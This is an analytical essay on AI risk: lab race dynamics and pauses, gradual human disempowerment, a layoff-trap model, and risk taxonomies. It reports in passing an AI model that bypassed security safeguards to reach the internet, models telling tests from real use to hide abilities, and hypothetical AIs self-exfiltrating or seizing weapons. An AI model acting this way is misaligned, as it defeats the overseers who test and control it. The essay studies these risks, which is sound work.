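Amodei adopted it in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to make AI systems safer. But he insisted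 that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither response endorsed the whole plan. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

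On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved to safety work and that more than 100 other employees were being transferred, although smaller-scale research continued.

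### How well the models fit

These pauses seem at first to count against the race models, because two of the leading companies chose to slow down without waiting for a binding agreement.

The length of the delay makes the contrast less sharp. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A company that uses part of its lead for safety behaves as the model predicts. It would be stronger evidence against the model if a company knowingly let a hostile rival overtake it by delaying.

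OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain this way if OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, because close rivals in the model take few precautions. One explanation is that their enmity is low and each would accept the other's success. Another is that the break-ins changed their estimates of the danger. A third is that caution may have been good for business, since a company whose AI attacks other organizations can face lawsuits and lose customers. All three are compatible with some competition, but not with a race in which only finishing first matters.

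The announcements are also difficult to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which is the trade-off in the model.

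Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Other evidence suggests that the race is getting faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data shortly before the delay. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. If that pace held, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks a year earlier. A pause of fixed length therefore forgoes more progress than before, and outside the pause there is less time to study each advance.

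### Whether the companies can agree

Both companies now say voluntary restraint is not enough. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to slow the most dangerous kinds of progress. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any developer can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. OpenAI answered the same day with its own essay, calling for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence and for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI was less specific about what the government should do.

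If the law required both teams in the original example to meet a safety level of at least 0.9, each would lose the same amount of speed, so the more capable team would still win. When capabilities are private or public, the chance of disaster would fall from about 50 per cent to 10 per cent or slightly less. This assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is much harder for a new AI system than in the model.

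Companies may not be able to make such a rule themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law. According to the Chinese edition of UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagreed that the industry needed one.

Governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Both reactions treat AI as a contest between nations, in which one side's restraint helps the other.

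Two modest steps towards coordination followed. In late September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An incident channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack, which matters if rivals are tempted by sabotage. But the talks don't slow AI development, and the accord is voluntary.

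Amodei himself supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that also has mixed effects in the model. The restrictions should widen the American lead and so give American companies more time for safety, but they could also make relations more hostile. With public capabilities, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.6. If restrictions increased the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.5.

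A race can also begin because people believe one is already under way. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race could itself be dangerous. If two governments each take the other's talk of victory as evidence that it is seeking dominance, both may hurry when neither otherwise would have. Such an effort can also continue after its original reason is gone. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, yet continued after Germany's defeat.

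Even if this objection is right, the race remains a Type-2a risk because mistaken fears still create real incentives, but checking beliefs about rivals becomes more valuable. Embedded evaluators could help if they let companies confirm each other's precautions, although Mowshowitz argues that companies have granted less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who publish how fast a company is improving might instead alarm its rivals, as the model's result on public capabilities suggests. They could avoid some of this danger by reporting whether the company has kept to agreed precautions without revealing how close it is to its next advance.

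## Gradual disempowerment as a Type-2b risk

Gradual disempowerment is the risk that people could lose control of their future as firms, governments and individuals each keep handing a little more of their work to AI. It doesn't require anyone to take a large gamble, whereas an AI race could end in disaster because one developer does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of control could become permanent even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

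### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, with many exceptions, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems depend on their work. This second influence is easy to overlook because every large economy and state so far has needed human work.

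In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. People therefore do most of the work and, by spending what they earn, decide what most of it is for. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages and, unless they got an income some other way, most of their say over what the economy produces.

Earlier machines replaced workers, but a calculator still needed a person who knew which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that judgement too, which would leave displaced workers with fewer new jobs to move into. Employers would have several reasons to make the change. They could copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a new employee needs years of education. When they employ people, they must pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety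 laws, but few such rules apply to AI. And if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

Culture depends on people to spread beliefs and customs, so a belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community. This limits harmful beliefs only loosely, as the long life of some harmful ideologies shows, and the limit would be weaker still if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

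States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff government offices. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could eventually generate the revenue and do the work of officials and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so can give less attention to their citizens.

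The comparison with oil states supports the argument only in part. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and army, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that didn't need people's work. The example of pensioners is limited in the same way. They keep a lot of influence after they stop working because they have votes and savings, but these are worth something because of institutions that other people still run.

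### How one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not protect people if the economy stops serving them, because the economy and the state can each influence the other. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the more workers they replaced, the more money they would have to spend on it.

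Using one system to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People could buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on their taxes. A government that protected people from AI propaganda would gain more control over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power would help against unresponsive officials, but it would leave the state more exposed if AI were manipulating the voters.

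This is not a good reason to reject redistribution, which may be the only way to keep people fed if wages collapse. But people's income is less secure when it depends on a government's goodwill than when the government needs them to earn it.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so methods for making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

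### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in a wealthy economy. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

| | Before | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
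|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's spending | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| People's share of the total | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Prices of what people buy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What people can buy, at the old prices | 70 | 100 | about 33 |

In the relative case, people can buy 43 per cent more than before, although AI businesses direct most of the economy. In the absolute case, those businesses have bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, and people can buy less than half of what they once could. The first case may make the second more likely, because people with a tenth of the economic power would find it harder to stop the price rises.

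Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, citizens might still vote while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Under absolute disempowerment, a state could treat its own citizens as a security risk.

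Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues regard its economic form as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cared only about living standards would prefer the middle column to the first. They are more cautious about culture, where they say relative disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself but would leave people less able to resist harmful changes.

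### A thousand firms replace their staff

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formally models why firms might replace workers even when every firm would be better off if none did. In the model, a firm that lays off staff also reduces the spending on which all firms depend.

Suppose there are 1,000 equal firms. Each pays its staff 40 and could save 10 by replacing them with AI that costs 30. The displaced workers recover only a quarter of their old income, so they lose 30. They would have spent half of that on the firms' products, so each firm that replaces its staff reduces the firms' combined sales by 15, and the loss is spread evenly across all 1,000.

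A firm that replaces its staff therefore saves 10 and loses only 0.015 in sales, a net gain of 9.985 whatever the other firms do. But if all the firms replace their staff, each saves 10 and loses 15 in sales, so each ends up 5 worse off. A firm that kept its staff while the rest replaced theirs would be almost 15 worse off, and the workers lose the most.

The trap can arise with only two firms. Each would bear half of the lost sales, or 7.5, which is still less than the saving of 10. Only a monopolist would bear the whole loss and choose to keep its staff. More competition makes the problem worse here, although people usually expect the opposite.

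In this simple version, firms replace either everyone or no one. In the fuller model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms replace some workers but not all. With one set of illustrative values and a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

The model also shows which policies would change a firm's incentive to replace its staff and which would only soften the damage. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whether or not a firm replaces its staff, so replacing them remains more profitable. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales but doesn't change the 9.985 that a firm gains from replacing its staff. An agreement between firms would collapse because each could profit more by breaking it. A tax of just under 15 on each replacement would remove the incentive by making the firm pay for the harm to the others.

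Retraining could also help. If displaced workers recovered half of their income instead of a quarter, each replacement would cost the firms 10 in sales and they would break even. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, each replacement would increase everyone's sales, and firms would automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that economies have often absorbed displaced workers at higher wages eventually. But the workers who lost their jobs have typically suffered large and lasting losses.

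The harm to firms in this model is lost demand, which is different from people losing influence. In relative disempowerment, demand might recover because AI-run businesses could buy as much as the workers used to. Each firm would then end up 10 better off after replacing its staff, and the firms would have no shared reason to stop. The harm to people as workers and citizens would still be an externality, but the firms would no longer face a collective action problem. A tax equal to their lost sales would be zero just when people were losing the most influence.

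### Applying the Type-2b definition

Bostrom defines a Type-2b vulnerability as one in which, at some level of technology and in the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. Gradual disempowerment is not one of his examples, so classifying it as Type-2b requires checking it against each part of this definition.

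The relevant level of technology would be AI that does nearly all kinds of work better or more cheaply than people. Under the semi-anarchic default condition, no world authority could stop countries from competing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries where people had the least influence might end up with the most powerful economies.

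Gradual disempowerment fits the incentives clause of the Type-2b definition best. Companies want to save on wages, officials want to process cases faster, and lonely people want companionship. These motives are ordinary, and few of these actors would notice any harm from their own choice.

It is less clear that each action is slightly damaging. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may save lives, and in a country where people still do nearly all the work, the effect on human influence is negligible. Serious harm may appear only after AI has taken over most important roles. Type-2b allows for such a threshold, but it would be much harder to find than one for carbon dioxide, because there is no agreed way to measure influence. Many of these actions also benefit other people, for example through cheaper goods, so a government couldn't treat every replacement of human workers with AI as pollution.

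The last clause is the hardest to satisfy. In the table's relative case, output is ten times higher and nobody has died, so the case meets neither of Bostrom's measures of devastation. In the absolute case, hunger could kill enough people to reach his threshold for deaths, but GDP would still be ten times its old level, so a government that watched only GDP would see a boom in both cases.

Relative disempowerment could still fall under Bostrom's existential version of the hypothesis, which covers the permanent blighting of "our future potential for realizing value", but only if the loss of influence is permanent. It also depends on whose future counts. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Bostrom has defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, whereas she focuses on humanity. If AI systems went on to live extremely valuable lives,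 the end of human influence might be terrible for people without blighting the potential Bostrom has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues don't face this difficulty in the same form, because they count humanity's permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe.

### Losing the means of correction

In ordinary Type-2b cases, the damage leaves people's ability to respond largely intact. Global warming doesn't stop people from voting, for example, and governments could still ban CFCs after manufacturers had used them for decades. In gradual disempowerment, people also lose the ability to make and enforce such bans.

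Suppose people begin with 90 per cent of the influence over a country's decisions, lose 4 percentage points a year, and need more than half to impose a ban on further automation. They have less than ten years to act. If the harm becomes obvious only in the twelfth year, nearly everyone may want the ban and still be unable to get it. The usual answer to a Type-2b vulnerability is that selfish people would vote for a rule that binds them all, but this works only while their votes decide what the government does.

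Among Bostrom's examples, the runaway mob is the most similar to gradual disempowerment, because refusing to join becomes more dangerous as the mob grows. But someone outside the mob could still call the police, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a situation in which the institutions that could intervene might have changed too. They warn that some of the harm may be hard to recognize in advance, which would make early action harder to justify.

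### When firms that refuse disappear

In Bostrom's definition, people act because they have an incentive. Kulveit and colleagues add selection, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone, since they expect those who resist the pressure to be "displaced by those who do not". Selection changes which firms exist, even when incentives don't change what any existing firm decides.

Suppose 5 per cent of a market's sales go to firms that have replaced their staff with AI, while every other firm refuses on principle to do so. If the ratio of the automated firms' sales to everyone else's rises by 20 per cent a year, the automated firms will have half the market after about 16 years and 93 per cent after 30, without any manager changing their mind.

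Selection makes kindness even less protective than it is in Bostrom's fraction-of-income model. In that model the danger depends on at least half of the population being willing to act, but in gradual disempowerment a small minority is enough because its share grows. In that respect, gradual disempowerment resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, where a few people can cause the disaster. But those few have the ordinary aim of making money, and the harm occurs only once they have outgrown their rivals.

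Selection could also favour firms that kept their staff, if enough customers paid more for human service or the law made automation expensive. It is probably weaker among states than among firms, because firms often go bankrupt but states seldom disappear. A state that limited AI might only become poorer than its neighbours. Even so, MacInnes and co-authors, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that competition between states has strongly affected how well those states treat their people.

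### A few powerful states and companies

Much of the harm might come from a small number of actors. Bostrom explains in a note why AI could make regimes more likely to kill large parts of their own populations, which is a special case of Type-2a. Today, a ruler who did this would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolt, and robots could take over the work.

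Bostrom adds that the same technology would probably weaken the ruler's motive for mass killing, because the police force could keep the ruler in power without it and automation would make people cheaper to support. If a decent living for everyone costs half of national income, and the economy then grows tenfold, the same living standard costs only 5 per cent, provided that prices don't rise. This would probably make massacres less likely, but people could still lose their influence, because a ruler who can easily afford to feed them and has nothing to fear from them has little reason to listen to them.

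Whether such a case is Type-2a or Type-2b depends on the size of each contribution. A shop that replaces one cashier does almost nothing to reduce human influence (Type-2b), whereas the government of a large country that automates its army and police removes a check on its power over hundreds of millions of people (Type-2a). A Type-2b process could also create a Type-2a vulnerability, because thousands of small replacements in the private sector could give the government tax revenue that no longer depends on its citizens' work.

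The companies that supply AI are also few. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes leading American AI research as concentrated in seven giant technology companies and a handful of others. Regulators might therefore be able to restrict automation through its suppliers, much as they restricted CFCs through the factories that made them. But these companies have a great deal to lose from such rules, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI developers already have reason to oppose some forms of regulation.

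### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh gives a different account of slow catastrophe, which she calls the accumulative hypothesis. Many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases. Most earlier writers held what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

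Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and AI surveillance has damaged trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

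Accumulated disruptions can make a society vulnerable to a shock it would once have survived. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10, and each of six disruptions lowers that limit by 1. The limit is then 4, so a shock of 5 causes a collapse. The six disruptions and the final shock all contribute to that collapse.

The hypothesis partly overlaps with Type-2b. It describes how harm accumulates, while Type-2b also requires that ordinary people have a reason to cause the harm. Some harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as job losses, meet that requirement, but others come from criminals and terrorists. The scenario ends in a global collapse, which would easily meet Bostrom's ordinary threshold, whereas the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep growing without people.

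Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began as a regional health crisis and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

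### Whether people would resist

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both portray society as too passive. In his view, they include only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow the process down. He also argues that they say too little about conflict and differences between countries.

Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results because institutions vary. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the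 Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

He proposes that people may react before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. If enough people believe that AI is about to make them powerless, they may force governments to restrict it, which could keep the prediction from coming true.

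The charge that both accounts use only positive feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries and discusses the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a growing crisis. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they partly answered Jedlička's objection before he made it. They expect competitors to displace firms and institutions that resist, and AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they become effective. Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss repression but considers their treatment of conflict marginal.

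He is right that a forecast without strikes, riots and elections is incomplete. But resistance must also succeed, and he concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived. He also accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest, and that past success in correcting technological mistakes does not guarantee success with AI.

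The timing of resistance may matter most. In the thousand-firm example, a boycott or strike that costs a firm more than 9.985 makes replacing its staff unprofitable. Screenwriters could impose such costs because studios still needed their scripts. Workers whom AI has already replaced can't strike, and consumers can't boycott a firm that sells only to other AI-run firms. Jedlička's mechanism is therefore most likely to work early, when people have the most power but the least evidence of harm.

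### What the labour evidence shows

Evidence about jobs is growing, but most of it concerns only the first steps of the argument. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. In their scenario, it would eventually fall towards zero. A stable share in the past doesn't rule this out, because they expect the change to come from a kind of AI that didn't exist for most of that period.

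Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas collect reports of layoffs linked to AI. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Over 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and AI was reportedly a main reason for more than half of those losses. These reports rely heavily on companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that it hired too many people. Even if AI had caused all 100,000 losses, they would equal less than 0.1 per cent of the American workforce.

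Estimates of workers' exposure to automation are much larger. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2024 study by Eloundou and co-authors, which estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers have jobs that include tasks language models could automate. This is not a forecast of unemployment, because a job can include such a task without being at risk, and it doesn't measure how many firms have adopted AI.

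Entry-level workers may feel the effects of AI first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors as an early sign that AI is affecting these workers disproportionately. This fits the worry that people will have fewer chances to build skills. But the effect on the workforce as a whole could still be small, and employers may also hire fewer beginners for other reasons, such as a downturn in their industry.

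None of these figures directly measures influence. Employment figures could mislead in either direction. A company could replace half of its staff while its managers still made every important decision, or it could keep all of its staff and let AI choose its investments, suppliers and new hires. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and AI's role in writing laws.

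## Whether sorting by incentive works better than sorting by cause

A classification of risks can fail by leaving some risks out, by putting the same risk in several categories, or by giving each risk exactly one category that doesn't help anyone reduce it. The first two failures are easy to avoid by accepting the third. For example, a doctor could sort every patient into "broken bone" or "no broken bone", but the second label would be useless for choosing a treatment.

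The tests are therefore whether each risk fits a category, whether it fits only one, and whether knowing the category suggests a remedy. The second test matters most to someone who wants to count risks. Someone choosing remedies can tolerate some overlap, because a risk that fits two categories needs both remedies.

### How published schemes deal with structure

Google DeepMind's plan sorts risks by what drives them. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the real world is complex, and structural risks come from "Incentives, culture, etc." Shah and colleagues write that these areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They would use measures against both misalignment and misuse if, for example, a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

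Three of the four areas do well on the third test. Developers can reduce misuse by restricting access and monitoring users. They can reduce misalignment by improving training and limiting what a system can do if the training fails. Ordinary testing and gradual deployment reduce mistakes. But structural risks often each need their own solution, which is a problem for a scheme meant to group risks with similar remedies.

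The label "structural" is useful here mainly as a warning that correcting one user or one system won't be enough. Nuclear instability and mass unemployment could both fit this description, although they have little else in common. In this scheme, the category is mostly for risks that don't fit the others.

The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks, and loss of control under malfunctions. It discusses competition separately, as part of why AI risks are hard to manage, because the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of safety.

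Their list of risks therefore has no separate entry for a race. This is defensible, because a race is not itself a harm, and listing it beside the accidents it causes would count the same danger twice. But a government that chose a remedy for each item on the list might overlook a measure that would reduce several of the risks at once. The word "systemic" can also cause confusion, because Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread deployment, while the EU's AI Act uses it for models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

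The largest collection of AI risks, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), uses a more detailed scheme. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. According to MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases, which makes 27 possible combinations.

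The "other" options let the taxonomy classify almost every risk, but it doesn't help much in choosing remedies. If a government uses AI to find enemy submarines and then launches a first strike, the cause is human, intentional and after deployment. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam emails gets the same classification, although preventing a first strike takes arms control and stopping fraud takes police work. When companies replace their workers with AI, the intent is unclear, because managers expect to save money but may not expect people to lose political influence.

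The taxonomy has these limits for this purpose, but they don't make it a bad one. Slattery and colleagues wanted to make risks easier to compare when researchers and companies describe them inconsistently, and they also provide a second classification by subject.

Competition is more prominent in a scheme that Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed in 2023. They identified four sources of catastrophic risk and matched each to a type of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, safety failures within organizations have an accidental one, and rogue AI systems have an internal one. AI races have an "environmental" cause, meaning the competitive conditions around developers.

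The Type-2 category explains more than a leftover "structural" one because it identifies a mechanism, in which rivals push each other to hand over decisions to AI before it is safe. But it includes both military races between a few states and commercial competition that gradually removes people from the economy. Two governments might end an arms race with a treaty, but many competing employers would need an outside authority to enforce a rule.

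Hendrycks and his co-authors also accept that their four sources overlap. For instance, a race might lead a company to spend less on information security, which lets a thief steal its AI model and use it in an attack. Every source except the rogue system contributes to this disaster. They conclude that people should pay more attention to broad measures that reduce many risks at once.

Another response to overlap is to stop using exclusive categories. MIT's *Repository Update* (2025) summarizes a framework by Chin that describes each catastrophic risk by seven attributes, including intent, linearity and reach. Chin applies it to six risks, among them sudden and gradual loss of control. A risk with a complicated profile then doesn't have to be placed in two categories. Incentives are not one of the seven attributes, but they could be added.

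### Six cases

The table compares Google DeepMind's four areas of risk with Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. Only the Type-2 vulnerabilities are defined by incentives, so on their own they would leave out several cases. Type-0 covers bad luck, and Type-1 covers easy destruction. The third and sixth cases assume that the AI's failure is bad enough to devastate civilization.

| Case | Place by cause | Place by type of vulnerability |
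|---|---|---|
| The Uber crash | Mistake, with structural causes | None, because the harm is too small |
| AI exposes missile submarines | Structural | Type-2a |
| A developer releases a dangerous AI too early | Misalignment or mistake, perhaps with structural causes | Type-2a if rivalry led to the release, Type-0 if the developers would have agreed to it anyway |
| Companies replace most of their workers | Structural | Type-2b, if the result is devastation |
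| A novice makes a pathogen with AI | Misuse | Type-1, if the method is easy and deadly enough |
| An AI fails after careful testing that all developers agreed was sufficient | Misalignment or mistake | Type-0 |

The Uber crash falls outside Bostrom's types only because it is below his threshold for devastation. Without that threshold, one could ask who had reason to switch off the brake. That would be a small group inside one company, which suggests changing the company's management or the rules it worked under. Sorting by incentive can therefore be useful for small harms too, even though Bostrom designed his types for very large ones.

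Both schemes have a single place for the submarine case, but it fits "structural" less well than it seems to. Shah and colleagues reserve that label for harms that couldn't have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour. But one government's firm decision not to strike could greatly reduce the danger, as in the earlier example of a nuclear crisis. The case isn't misuse either, because they define misuse as use against the developer's intent, and a military that builds a submarine-tracking system wants to track submarines. The Type-2a label fits better because it identifies a few governments and their reason to strike.

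The early release example shows why both kinds of information matter. Suppose a developer has a 60 per cent chance of releasing a system too early, and a system released too early has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 12 per cent. Engineers could cut this to 6 per cent by halving the chance that the released system causes a catastrophe, and an agreement between developers could do the same by halving the chance of early release. Both measures together would cut the risk to 3 per cent.

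The two numbers may not be independent, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that safety improvements can tempt competitors to take more risks. Someone who classified the disaster only as misalignment would have no particular reason to look for this effect.

When AI replaces workers, calling the risk "structural" correctly implies that no single employer is responsible for the outcome, and calling it Type-2b adds that ordinary cost savings are enough to cause it. That is a reason to prefer a tax or a law to an appeal to managers' consciences. But it is unsettled whether this case fits any of Bostrom's types, because people might lose most of their influence without the deaths or economic collapse that he requires.

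The schemes agree most closely on the novice with a pathogen, since misuse and Type-1 both focus on people with harmful aims. But one success by such a novice would not prove that a Type-1 vulnerability existed.

Competition could still contribute by weakening the safeguards on AI models, but Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that it doesn't always do so. In 2025, several competing companies accepted some inconvenience and added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

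In the last case, the cause-based scheme is more useful. The developers agreed on the testing and would have gone ahead without any rivalry, so they needed better tests rather than different incentives to compete. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe models increasingly distinguishing tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability escape even a careful examination. Classifying the failure as Type-0 rules out a coordination problem, but engineers also need to know whether the system concealed the ability or the testers never looked for it.

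### When the AI system is the agent

The Type-2 category assumes actors with the ordinary human motives that Bostrom describes in his semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that terms like "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for lifeforms very different from humans. The same difficulty arises with an AI system that pursues its own goals.

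Suppose an AI system seizes control of a country's weapons against its developers' wishes. It resembles the apocalyptic residual in Type-1, but that type concerns technology that dangerous people find easy to use, and nobody is using this system. It also resembles the powerful actor in Type-2a, but an ordinary person in its position wouldn't necessarily do the same, and a treaty between governments wouldn't change its goals. Type-0 fits if the developers had agreed that the system was safe, although "bad luck" is an odd description of a deliberate attack.

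If the developers knew about the danger and released the system because of a race, Type-2a describes their decision well, but it doesn't describe the system's behaviour. "Misalignment" describes that behaviour and leads directly to the question of how to give the system different goals or prevent it from acting on the ones it has.

Bostrom has limited hopes for changing people's motives, partly because it is so hard to influence billions of people. Developers can retrain an AI model, however, and all copies of the model then share the change. If a million copies were each doing slight damage, one developer might be able to correct them all. A problem involving many AI actors could therefore be easier to solve than one involving as many people, provided that the retraining worked, which is far from certain.

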